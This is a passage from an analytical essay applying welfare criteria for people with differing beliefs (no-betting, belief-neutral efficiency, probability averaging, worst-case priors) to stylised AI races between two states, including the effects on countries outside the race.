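In the third race, the criteria give opposite results. Both sides want to race, although by their shared estimate of the danger it would lose them 2 in total. Racing is still better under the no-betting criterion, because both would want it if they believed that the risk was 5% and the odds of winning were even. The criterion can be met using any such belief, even one that neither side holds. Gilboa and colleagues reason that when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they may all be.

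This makes the no-betting criterion easy to satisfy. Gilboa and colleagues point out that adding a possibility of "eternal bliss" to a model can turn a bet into an approved trade, even if everybody thinks bliss is impossible. The same would happen in the first AI race if the model included any outcome in which racing benefits both sides. Since many people expect advanced AI to benefit everyone, the criterion is a weak safeguard here. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which each person's beliefs must imply that everyone gains. The first and third races fail it because each side's beliefs imply that the other would lose by racing.

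The fourth race is the hardest to judge. Its total value is zero when

20 × (1 − risk) = 200 × risk

which gives a risk of 9.1%. A puts the risk at 20% and calculates that racing would lose the two sides 24 in total. B puts it at 1% and calculates a gain of 17.8. The no-betting criterion can't rank the race and the pause because A wants to pause and B wants to race. The belief-neutral criterion can't rank them because the total is negative by A's estimate and positive by B's. It could if both estimates were on the same side of 9.1%, however far apart they were.

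In this fourth race, B expects to gain at even odds because it thinks AI is fairly safe. The argument in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that actors who don't know which of them will win all expect to lose from an uncoordinated race, therefore also depends on how risky they think AI is. Uncertainty about the winner is enough to remove the appeal of the first race, where each side would expect −5 at even odds.

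Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Bob thinks that the pillow is poisonous and that removing it would benefit the public. The bet is then worthwhile under Bob's beliefs but wasteful under Joe's. They advise a planner not to intervene in such cases. In an AI race, not intervening isn't neutral, because B would keep racing and A would bear a risk it considers far too high.

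### Choosing which probability to use

A planner who has to decide anyway could average the two estimates, 20% and 1%, to get 10.5%, at which the race is wasteful. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give some support for averaging. Suppose society must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities involved. They show that society's beliefs must then be a weighted average of individual beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of individual values.

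The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though, and the answer here depends on them. The race is wasteful if the planner gives A's estimate more than about 43% of the weight. The answer also depends on the type of average. If the planner instead takes the geometric mean of the two sides' odds, the risk is 4.8% and the race is worthwhile.

Averaging can also ignore evidence. Suppose both sides start at 1%, and each runs a secret study that is right 80% of the time. Both studies are alarming, so each side raises its estimate to 3.9%. Any average is also 3.9%, which makes the race look worthwhile. But the two studies together imply a risk of 13.9%, which makes it wasteful. Mongin makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, and notes that the problem goes away if the two people tell each other their estimates. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the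 averaging theorem's condition can require society to reject what everyone would prefer after properly pooling their private information. This objection doesn't apply if A and B have no secret evidence and only started from different priors, but then an average is a compromise that there is no particular reason to think accurate.

The planner could ask experts instead. Gilboa and colleagues quote Robert Aumann's remark that it can make sense to ask experts about probabilities, but not about one's own tastes. But experts disagree about AI as much as the two sides do. After the eight-week debate described earlier, the two groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe were still 20% and 0.12%. Those figures aren't estimates of the risk from a race, but if they were, they would fall on opposite sides of 9.1%, and the planner's conclusion would largely depend on which experts it chose.

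A planner can also reach a different conclusion by asking experts for their estimates instead of their recommendations. Suppose one expert thinks catastrophe is 20% likely but would do only 60 units of harm to the two sides, while another thinks it is 2% likely but would do 800. If controlled AI is worth 20, both experts recommend racing, the first expecting a gain of 4 and the second a gain of 3.6. But their average probability of 11% and average harm of 430 imply an expected loss of about 30. The statistician Howard Raiffa noticed this possibility in 1968 and thought the probabilities and values should be averaged separately. At the least, a planner should ask experts for their estimates as well as their recommendations.

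A third option is to judge the race by the worst belief in the range, as in the worst-case rule discussed earlier. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that considers only weighted averages of its members' beliefs, so it adds no doubt beyond their disagreement. In the fourth race, the worst of these beliefs is A's 20%, so a cautious planner would choose the pause.

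The objection is that this lets the most pessimistic party decide and gives every party that wants a pause a reason to exaggerate the risk. Mudekereza (2025) finds a similar problem in a more general model in *Robust Social Planning*, which opens with the question of how to regulate AI when experts disagree. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare but worries that people's beliefs are mistaken ends up adopting one person's belief and ignoring the rest. Such a planner distrusts compromises between beliefs because a mixture of two models of the world may be less well supported than either model alone. The planner can average beliefs under a different condition on what society must respect, but only if people have different tastes and some of them share a belief.

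In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues for leaning towards delay when the risks are deeply uncertain, because waiting too long only postpones or forgoes benefits, which Tan calls finite and recoverable, while deploying too early could ruin everyone. This is a good argument if the benefits are mostly economic. But if AI would have cured fatal diseases, the people who died during the delay could never recover that benefit, and Jones's calculations showed how much the prospect of longer lives can raise the risk worth taking.

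### Whose losses count

Even with an agreed probability, a state may deploy AI too early because it counts only its own losses. To measure this, Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner who adds up both states' payoffs. As before, π is the chance of control, I the investment and D the cost of catastrophe to each state. The planner deploys only if AI is worth more than

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

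The catastrophe cost is multiplied by 2 because a catastrophe ruins both states. In the earlier example, with an investment of 1, a catastrophe cost of 100 and an 80% chance of control, a state prefers leading to following once AI is worth more than 1.25, and expects to gain from deploying once it is worth more than 26.25. The planner waits until it is worth 51.25. So a state that faced no pressure from a rival, and fully counted the danger to itself, would still deploy too soon.

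Tan's planner has a single estimate of the chance of control. If A puts that chance at 40% and B at 80%, the value AI must exceed for the planner to consider deployment worthwhile is 302.5 by A's estimate and 51.25 by B's. When the belief-neutral criterion is applied to the sum of payoffs, deployment is therefore wasteful if AI is worth less than 51.25 and worthwhile if it is worth more than 302.5, but the result is inconclusive in between. Tan's planner also assigns zero value to losing a winner-take-all race, although Tan describes losing as a loss of sovereignty. Counting that loss as a harm would raise both thresholds.

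The largest omission is the people who live outside the two powers. Tan acknowledges that other states may join the race and leaves a full model of this to future work, but a catastrophe would also harm countries with no AI programme. If the rivals are the United States and China, they have about a fifth of the world's people. Suppose the harm is proportional to population, so that a catastrophe in the fourth race costs the world 1,000 instead of 200. The race then breaks even at a risk of about 2% if outsiders get none of the benefits of controlled AI, but still at 9.1% if the benefits are also proportional to population. Whether the race is worth its risks to the world therefore depends heavily on how widely the winner would share the benefits.

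The no-betting criterion covers outsiders, since it requires the agreement of everyone the change would make better or worse off in at least one possible outcome. A country that could be ruined by the race and had nothing to gain from it would never agree, so the criterion would no longer support the third race if even one such country were counted. Under the belief-neutral criterion, counting outsiders' losses makes racing look worse, but including their beliefs as well can only widen the range of estimates that must give the same ranking, so more races would go unranked.
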